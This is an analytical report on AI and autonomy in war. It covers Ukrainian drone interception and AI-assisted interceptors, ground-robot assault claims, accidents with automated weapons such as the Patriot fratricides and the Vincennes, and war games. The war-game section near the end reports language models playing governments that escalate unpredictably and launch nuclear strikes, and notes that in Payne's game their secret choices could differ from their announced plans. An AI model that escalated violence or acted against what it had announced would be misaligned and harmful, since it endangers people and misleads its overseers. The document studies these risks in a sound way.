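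The General Staff reported that Ukraine shot down 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds in October, including 89 per cent of the conventional drones and 66 per cent of the jets (UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026)). Those rates imply that about 3,900 of the Shaheds were jets and that Ukraine shot down about 2,600 of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jets shot down. The official figures are therefore consistent with one another, although this does not show that they are true.

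The share of jets that Ukraine's defences stopped nearly doubled between July and late November, but Russia launched so many more that the number getting through each week was still higher than in July. In the last full week of November, jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the drones Russia launched, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. They made up an even larger share of the drones that got through, which *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts as 255 jets and roughly 70 others.

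In April, before the jets arrived in large numbers, Ukraine failed to stop 722 of 6,583 drones, according to Defence Ministry figures in Censor.NET's *Ukrainian air defense forces intercepted nearly 6,000 Russian drones and missiles* (2026). That is about 170 a week, and the late-November figure was almost twice as high. Some drones that escape interception crash or miss.

In *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, the private analyst Owl Insight (2026) counted 6,421 drones in Russia's night attacks in November. About 44 per cent were jet-powered, and Ukraine shot down about 82 per cent of all the drones.

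The jet-powered drones also brought crewed aircraft back into a fight that was increasingly between machines alone. The General Staff says F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters now play a significant role against these drones, alongside anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*). Some of the new interceptors in testing had shot down dozens of the jet drones by October, few compared with that month's total of 2,688.

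Ukraine is also trying uncrewed guns. By October it had placed more than a dozen AI-driven turrets near Kyiv, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026) reports that an anti-aircraft brigade claimed in November that its ground robot had shot down a jet-powered Shahed drone.

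Russia has tried to protect its attack drones as well as speed them up. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, wrote in January that some carried air-to-air missiles and others carried rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind interceptor pilots. Human pilots watching screens still flew those interceptors.

### How much of the work software does

Artificial intelligence played a small part in most of these interceptions. "Our pilots mostly operate manually," the Lazar's Group commander told Military Times in March, explaining that AI features sometimes did not work.

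Varenikova describes a SkyFall demonstration of a newer system, with a replica Shahed as the target. The pilot flew the interceptor into the air with a hand controller. The software detected the replica long before he could have and marked it with a green square on his screen. He flew closer until he could see its outline clearly, set the software to track it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was near enough, he pressed a button to make it strike. SkyFall had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions.

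A system that Fedorov described in June goes further. He says in Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* that it automates 95 per cent of an interception and has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the targets move, selects one and orders the strike. The software then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, recognises it, locks on and destroys it. Fedorov counts the launch as part of the automated process, but Varenikova reports that the system, made by the company MaXon, cannot yet start a launch by itself.

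A person in the loop selects the target, so despite the headline this is terminal guidance extended over most of the flight, not an autonomous weapon system as defined here. Fedorov did not explain what the 95 per cent measures. If it measures the number of steps or the time they take, the remaining 5 per cent still includes the decision about what to attack.

Few kills depended on such software. SkyFall told Varenikova in June that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, out of thousands of interceptions. Even 99 out of 2,000 would be less than 5 per cent. These counts come from one manufacturer with a product to sell, and neither the Air Force nor Syrskyi separates AI-assisted kills from the rest in the monthly totals.

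That proportion will probably rise. SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack, and Ukraine hopes that one pilot will eventually be able to supervise several at once. Some armed ground robots already use AI to pick out small enemy drones. In another SkyFall test, staff walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. The software locked onto one of them and waited for the pilot to order an attack or call it off. Varenikova concludes that requiring a person's approval is now more an ethical limit than a technical one, though telling friends from enemies is still a serious problem.

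Less is known about the Russian side. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and choose its own targets using an onboard computer. If so, the V2U fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system better than anything in Fedorov's account. But the description comes from Russia's enemy, and even if the drone can choose targets, that doesn't show how often Russian crews let it do so. Most Shaheds are simpler. They fly without supervision to coordinates that a person entered before launch, and they don't choose targets.

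### Four claims about ground robots

Several Ukrainian operations have been called the first robot assault, partly because each was the first of a slightly different kind. The earliest was near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. In December 2024 the National Guard's Khartiia Brigade announced that it had attacked Russian positions there with ground robots and small flying drones but no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns, and others laid or cleared mines. The brigade's soldiers planned the attack and steered the machines remotely. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, repeated the claim, but its source was the brigade's spokesman.

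In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without sending in soldiers. By its account, flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives hit a Russian position, and the survivors surrendered as another robot approached. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. The brigade's video is better evidence than a statement alone, but the brigade chose and edited the footage. Russian soldiers had surrendered to flying drones before, so the new element was the ground robots' role.

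The Third Army Corps, which grew out of the same brigade, reported that a ground robot with a heavy machine gun had held a defensive position for 45 days. Its crew operated it remotely and serviced and reloaded it about every two days. The report came from the unit that used the robot, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often and how strongly the Russians attacked.

Zelenskyy made the best-known claim in April 2026, when he announced that uncrewed systems alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war. The machines he described were again under human control. The capture may have happened but not been the first, because machines also took a Russian position in the brigade's account of July 2025. The evidence for Zelenskyy's claim is mainly the Ukrainian government's word.

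RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) accepts the capture as a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks because these are cheap and easy to repair. Infantry can climb, jump and wade through places where these robots get stuck, and many defended positions are in such places.

Ground robots also need a constant link to their operators. Hills and bad weather can interrupt a radio signal even without jamming, and an explosion or rough ground can cut a fibre-optic cable. A robot would need a lot of computing power to drive across a battlefield without a link. RAND says the autonomous features of ground robots have so far mostly handled narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that the software has identified.

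RAND therefore expects robots to be most useful in support roles. They already carry supplies to the front, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. This spares soldiers, which matters a great deal to Ukraine because it has fewer of them than Russia and because either side can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front.

RAND's caution fits the four claims because each concerns a small local action, and none shows that robots can take and hold ground along a whole front. RAND's forecast applies to "the immediate future", and better machines could overcome the practical obstacles it describes.

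### Air-combat trials

In the air, software has operated more independently in trials than in the war. The best-known early test was a set of simulated dogfights that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. A program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights. The contest favoured the software, which had its opponent's exact position at every moment. A real aircraft has to estimate this from imperfect sensors. The program could also make risky head-on attacks that training rules forbid for pilots.

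DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. Software first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew close-range combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could take over, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The organisers did not announce who won. The flights showed that software could control a real fighter safely under test conditions, but not that it could find an enemy, identify it correctly and decide whether to attack.

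Two uncrewed American prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The US Air Force wants such aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. Late that year, the Turkish company Baykar and Boeing in Australia each reported that an uncrewed jet had shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. In Boeing's test, the crew of another aircraft authorised the shot. By the start of 2026, uncrewed combat aircraft had flown and fired successfully in tests but had no record of fighting other aircraft in war. The fighters that chased jet-powered Shaheds over Ukraine in 2026 were crewed.

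### Bearing on the two claims

Uncrewed systems carry out a large share of the attacks in the war in Ukraine, which is the better-supported part of the machine-war claim. The commander of Lazar's Group estimates that strike drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of confirmed hits on Russian equipment and personnel, and that interceptors account for most of the rest. Much of what uncrewed systems destroy in the air is also uncrewed.

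Drones still kill people in large numbers on the ground. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claim to have killed or wounded 20,025 Russian soldiers in November 2026, up from 13,468 in September (UA.News' *New Record* (2026)). That would be nearly a third of the Russian casualties Ukraine claimed for the month. One side's count of the other's casualties should be treated with caution, but there is no sign that the growth of drone fleets has moved the fighting away from people. People are also at risk when interceptors fight Shahed drones over cities, because a Shahed that gets through can hit an apartment block. Russian air attacks killed 17 people in Kyiv on 20 August.

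These battles provide much less evidence about loss of control, because a person chose the target in nearly every interception. Thousands of successful flights under remote control cannot show that a more independent system would obey commands.

A remotely operated drone can still lose its link to the pilot. In February SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces had obtained illegally, and some Ukrainian units on the same network lost their connections too. In October new restrictions on American satellite services again exposed Ukraine's dependence on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). As with ordinary jamming, the army loses the use of its drones, but nobody has turned them against it.

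The AI-assisted interceptions are more relevant, but there are too few of them to prove much. Software that chose the wrong target 5 per cent of the time would still have almost a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 60 engagements (0.95^60 is about 0.046). Even that calculation holds only if manufacturers report every mistake, and in the systems described so far a person had already approved the target.

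The risk of error would grow if interceptors began to launch and choose targets without human approval. Ukrainian helicopters shot down more than 440 Russian drones in May, and crewed fighters now hunt the jet-powered ones. An automatic interceptor in the same airspace would have to tell these aircraft apart from its targets within seconds.

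## What accidents with automated weapons show

For decades, air-defence crews have had to tell friendly aircraft from targets within seconds, often using software that can fire by itself. Most well-documented accidents with automated weapons come from this work. Nearly all are errors rather than other kinds of loss of control, and in several, people also made mistakes.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

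The US Army took Patriot missile batteries to the 2003 invasion of Iraq to shoot down ballistic missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with such systems for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s designed to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where its radar also picks up friendly aircraft.

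Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the aircraft's flight path matched a Patriot battery's computer criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

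The board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes, and the Tornado's equipment for the other had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could see little of the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The American investigation put more weight on the Tornado's faulty transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

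Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire without a second check. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

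Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that supports part of his case. After 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, some of the skills Patriot officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

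The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, said Patriot was poorly matched to a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. At one flight in 1,000, more than 80 per cent would be wrong. An alarm would then be a poor reason to fire, even though the software had classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

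The two fratricides were a tiny fraction of the 41,000 sorties but 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The board counted eight of the nine engagements against Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and those missiles caused no coalition deaths. After the second fratricide, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, but Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting.

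### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. Early accounts described a computer out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that a "computerised" gun had fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (The Register, 2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch.

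The defence minister, Lekota (2007), gave a quite different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. He told parliament that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and that their crews had set them to manual. In that mode the crew aims at a target and clamps the barrel in place, whereas in electric mode a computer keeps the barrel within set boundaries. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung to the left and fired along the row, though no sensor had picked out the soldiers as targets.

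The burst was too short for anyone to react. Lekota said the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported eight shells in two seconds. Eight shells is the more plausible count, because guns of this type fire about nine rounds a second from each barrel.

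A military board of inquiry concluded that a mechanical link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disagreed about negligence. He argued that the gun must have lacked end-stops, physical barriers that would have stopped it from swinging so far and cut its power. People might therefore have prevented the deaths by inspecting the pins or fitting end-stops before the exercise, but not once the gun began to turn.

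### The Vincennes and later naval accidents

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner climbing and received its civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after takeoff, the captain authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

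The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. It blamed the crew's misreading of their screens on stress and the expectation of an attack. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The displays made the mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it off a smaller one and work out for themselves whether the plane was rising or falling.

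The captain was in the loop throughout and had minutes to question the report. Requiring human approval doesn't prevent every error, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification and the Vincennes crew rejected correct data. An automatic mode might also have fired on the airliner, depending on its settings, because the aircraft was unresponsive and flying towards the ship. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Vincennes case alongside the Patriot fratricides and the shooting down of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

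Thirty-six years later, on 22 December 2024, another cruiser of the same class, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after misidentifying it during a period of missile and drone attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement. The ship also narrowly missed a second jet, but nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many problems that contributed, some of them systemic. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat.

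Pilots make similar mistakes without an automated weapon to mislead them. In March 2026 friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. The US military first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Three people familiar with the early findings told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired one missile at each jet, according to a Greek report by Newsbomb. Reuters could not confirm their account.

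### Uncrewed boats in trials

Newer uncrewed systems have failed in less dramatic ways. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He survived. A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human mistakes. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats stopped during a Navy exercise that May because their software rejected its inputs.

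These were failures of navigation and control, and none of the boats fired a weapon. During a trial, stopping is usually the safe response to a fault, but a motionless boat is an easy target in combat, so a navy might be tempted to make its boats keep going despite faults.

### The Libyan drone

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people stems from a March 2021 report on Libya's civil war by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel described a 2020 episode in which government forces pursued retreating troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that the troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. It added that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

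The panel described what the Kargu-2 was programmed to do, which does not show that its crew used it that way in that attack. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had picked a target by itself there or had killed anyone. The head of STM, who had a commercial interest in defending the drone, later said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel published no flight records that could show whether the drone had attacked without that command.

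The story became more alarming as others retold it. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote in May 2021 that the drone "may have" hunted down soldiers, and that if anyone had died it would have been the first known killing by an autonomous weapon. Two years later Asia Times summarised his cautious account, but claimed in one photo caption that the Kargu-2 "sometimes has a mind of its own" and in another caption that autonomous drones had shown they could act against their operators' wishes.

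Nothing in the panel's account supports those captions. If the drone chose its targets, it attacked the troops its operators were fighting. That would be important evidence that armies already use autonomous weapons against people, but not that the drone disobeyed or even made an error.

### Why complex systems fail in unexpected ways

The sociologist Charles Perrow called some disasters "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable in certain systems. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can understand and stop it.

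Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the theory to weapons and retells Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and its warning light also failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

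The F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory closely. Interference, the standby rule, an ambiguous order, automatic mode and the interceptor's seeker combined in a way nobody had planned for. The standby rule even turned a routine order to get ready into an order to fire. The South African accident fits less well. A part broke and released a gun that should have stayed still, which is more like an ordinary mechanical failure. Better inspections might have prevented it without anyone having to foresee a strange chain of events.

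Scharre argues that testing can reduce this kind of risk but cannot remove it. He cites estimates that very careful testing can bring software down to between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them harmless. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same effort would be impractical for much larger programs.

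The theory explains accidents better than it predicts them. It implies that accidents will happen over a long enough time, but not how often, so a weapon with no accidents so far would not disprove it. The theory is also compatible with the Navy's view that the Gettysburg shootdown was preventable, because each accident may look preventable afterwards even though a commander can't guard in advance against every combination of small failures.

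### How much damage a fault can do before someone intervenes

Scharre compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do after a fault appears and before a person can correct it. That harm depends on the weapon's power, range, speed and ammunition, and on how soon a person can act. He imagines the same faulty targeting software in four radar-hunting weapons: the HARM missile and the Harpy, which both exist, and two hypothetical drones that can return to base.

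| Weapon | Search time | Wrong targets it could hit | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | about 4.5 minutes | one | stop launching more |
| Harpy | over 2.5 hours | one | stop launching more, but perhaps not recall those in flight |
| Drone that needs approval for each strike | hours | usually one before the fault is clear | refuse further strikes |
| Drone that needs no approval | perhaps 8 to 24 hours | as many as it has missiles for | perhaps nothing until it returns |

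A Harpy carries only one warhead, but it can search a far larger area than a HARM and so has more chances to find a wrong target. The main value of human approval in this comparison is that an operator who sees a mistake can refuse the next strike, although the first strike may still be wrong.

The danger grows when many weapons use the same software, because one fault can make them all fail together. Suppose an army has 100 drones with separate human operators, and each operator has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on any day. The army should expect about one mistake a day. Suppose instead that the drones operate without approval and share a fault, and that each day there is a 1 per cent chance of conditions that trigger it in all of them. The average is still one faulty drone a day, but the army would typically have months without trouble and then a day when all 100 failed.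 During those months, commanders could become more confident in the drones even though the daily risk had not fallen.

What happens on that day depends on how quickly people can intervene. Suppose each drone carries four missiles and can fire one every two minutes, and the fault makes all 100 aim at friendly radars. The table assumes that every missile hits:

| Human control | Friendly radars hit |
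|---|---|
| Operators approve each strike, catch 90 per cent of the mistakes and halt the fleet after the first round | 10 |
| A supervisor stops the whole fleet within one minute | 100 |
| A supervisor needs five minutes | 300 |
| Nobody can intervene | 400 |

A supervisor who needs five minutes prevents only a quarter of the damage. The example assumes that all the drones meet the triggering conditions at once, which a real fleet might not. But Scharre describes a case in which eight F-22 fighters did. On their first deployment to the Pacific, they lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testing had missed.

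Scharre argues that people are less likely to fail together, because different people in the same situation often make different decisions. That is generally true, but the Patriot fratricides show that crews with the same training and the same misplaced confidence may repeat each other's mistakes. Shared software is also easier to correct, because engineers who find a fault can repair it in every drone at once, while retraining 100 operators takes longer and may not work on all of them.

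### Takeover by an enemy

An enemy can misdirect a weapon without seizing its controls by feeding it false information, which Scharre calls spoofing. Ukraine broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals to lead Shahed drones away from their targets. In late 2024 a Belarusian monitoring group recorded dozens of them entering Belarus, Russia's ally, and analysts attributed many of the diversions to spoofing. A drone's entry into Belarus does not prove that it was spoofed, since damage or a navigation fault could also send it off course.

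The false signals could send a drone the wrong way, but nobody has shown that Ukraine could choose new targets for large numbers of drones. Hackers have taken more control of civilian machines. Scharre cites a 2015 demonstration in which two hackers took over a moving car's steering, brakes and transmission. They had found a weakness in software that many cars shared. An enemy who found a weakness in a weapon's software could try it on every weapon of that type.

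### Missing records

None of the weapons in these accidents had aims of its own. The Patriot units acted on false information, the Vincennes crew misread correct information, and the South African gun accident involved no targeting decision. The cases are strong evidence that automated weapons can kill the wrong people faster than anyone can react, but almost no evidence that a weapon would turn against its own side.

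Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate from these accidents either, because armed forces do not publish how often such weapons run safely. Even if 100 weapons ran for 1,000 hours each without an accident, statisticians could say with about 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below three per 100,000 hours. That limit would hold in wartime only if conditions were similar. A Patriot battery could have run for thousands of quiet hours in peacetime without facing the crowded airspace of 2003.

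Armed forces also withhold much of what they know. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot study but kept the full report classified. The investigation into White's death took more than 20 months to appear (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). In South Africa, the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes politicians from an opposition party demanding the report on the shooting, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows the same party still asking for it under a later minister.

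Near misses are even easier to overlook. Hawley recalls several anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode almost caused it to shoot down friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. None were lost, and the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it reduced the training and experience levels of its crews.

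## What war games show

Accidents with automated weapons leave records, though armies keep many of these records secret. There is no record of a war between autonomous fleets, or of a nuclear crisis in which AI systems advised both governments, so researchers have to study these events through war games. Players in these games make decisions for commanders or governments in an invented conflict.

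In some war games, human players command hypothetical autonomous weapons. These games can show how officers and officials might use such weapons. In other games, language models play the governments. These games show what a model does when it is told to lead a government, and they don't have to include autonomous weapons.

### People commanding imagined machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, draws on a war game in which the players had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended. This resembles a runaway interaction, although the players had decided how much freedom to give the machines.

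During the conflict, players sometimes changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve. Letting patrol drones fire without approval, for example, makes a threat more convincing, but a false alarm could then start the shooting. According to the report, machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

The report also suggests that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, probably because a lost drone is easier to ignore than a dead crew. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. One game cannot show how often machine speed would cause trouble, and that speed was an assumption of the game.

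War games with imagined weapons can teach players how to fight with those weapons, but not whether anyone could build them. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. If designers give an autonomous vehicle a 60 per cent chance of hitting its target, the game cannot test whether a real vehicle could do the same.

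A larger game came from the Hoover Institution, where Jacquelyn Schneider directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider co-wrote, describes a game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan.

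In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers randomly told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they varied the training of its crew in the same way. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. This is worrying if it means that experts pay little attention to a weapon's reliability, but 48 teams are too few to be sure. If 18 of 24 teams had allowed automatic fire with the accurate weapon and 12 of 24 with the inaccurate one, the difference would still not have been significant by the usual standard.

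In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had recommended, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again 94 per cent of the time. Of the teams that had first tried to de-escalate, 65 per cent now turned aggressive. The misfire was an error in the sense used here, but because the organisers had scripted it, the game can't show how often such errors would happen, only how people might respond to one.

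The same limit applies to exercises about a machine revolt. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a series of RAND exercises with a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. Officials can use such a scenario to rehearse their response, but the insurgency is a premise of the exercise, not a finding.

### Language models as governments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early war game played by language models. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The experiment used five models from 2023. Four had received further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without that training.

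On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 available actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, or 150 altogether. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the "neutral" one with no attack.

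They measured the result with an escalation score. A de-escalatory action scored −2, an action that kept the status quo scored 0 and military posturing scored 4. Non-violent escalation scored 12, violence 28 and nuclear action 60. The table gives the averages for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions per simulation | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
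| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

Rivera and colleagues concluded that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn, and every model built up its armed forces over time. GPT-4-Base output "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for using its nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5's stated reason for one full nuclear attack was to remove a rival's new nuclear weapons.

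A higher score does not always mean more violence, however. A nation that takes one posturing action and one de-escalatory action still scores 2. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama-2-Chat took an average of six, yet GPT-4 scored more than twice as high. This is partly because Llama-2-Chat took fewer actions overall. The published percentages imply roughly 250 per simulation, compared with about 760 for GPT-4. Scores were higher at the end of the simulations than at the start, but most of the increases were not statistically significant.

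AI companies have since released several generations of newer models, so these numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The tested models already differed widely in 2023, so one model's results are not a safe guide to another's.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

Counting a model's attacks does not show whether people would have done better, so Lamparth and colleagues gave the Hoover game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment, simulating whole teams of players. The models chose from the same 21 actions as the experts, seven in the first move and 14 in the second.

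The researchers compared how often people and models chose each action. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. The newer models were less like the experts on this measure. All three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to use the AI weapon, but only to find targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at the Chinese vessels or to let the weapon work fully automatically.

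This work had mixed results, though Payne, who ran his own experiment two years later, summarises it as finding models significantly more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggression as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. All three models became more aggressive when they had to write out a discussion between the players before deciding. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level, while GPT-4o tended to go beyond it.

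The simulated discussions were poor imitations of real meetings. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to the team's actions. An army that used such a model to predict an enemy's behavior could therefore get the same answer for a cautious enemy as for a reckless one.

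### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move and announced a planned action. Each then secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The choice did not have to match the announcement. Payne gave each option a value from −95 to 1,000, hidden from the players, and measured how far each side escalated and which side won.

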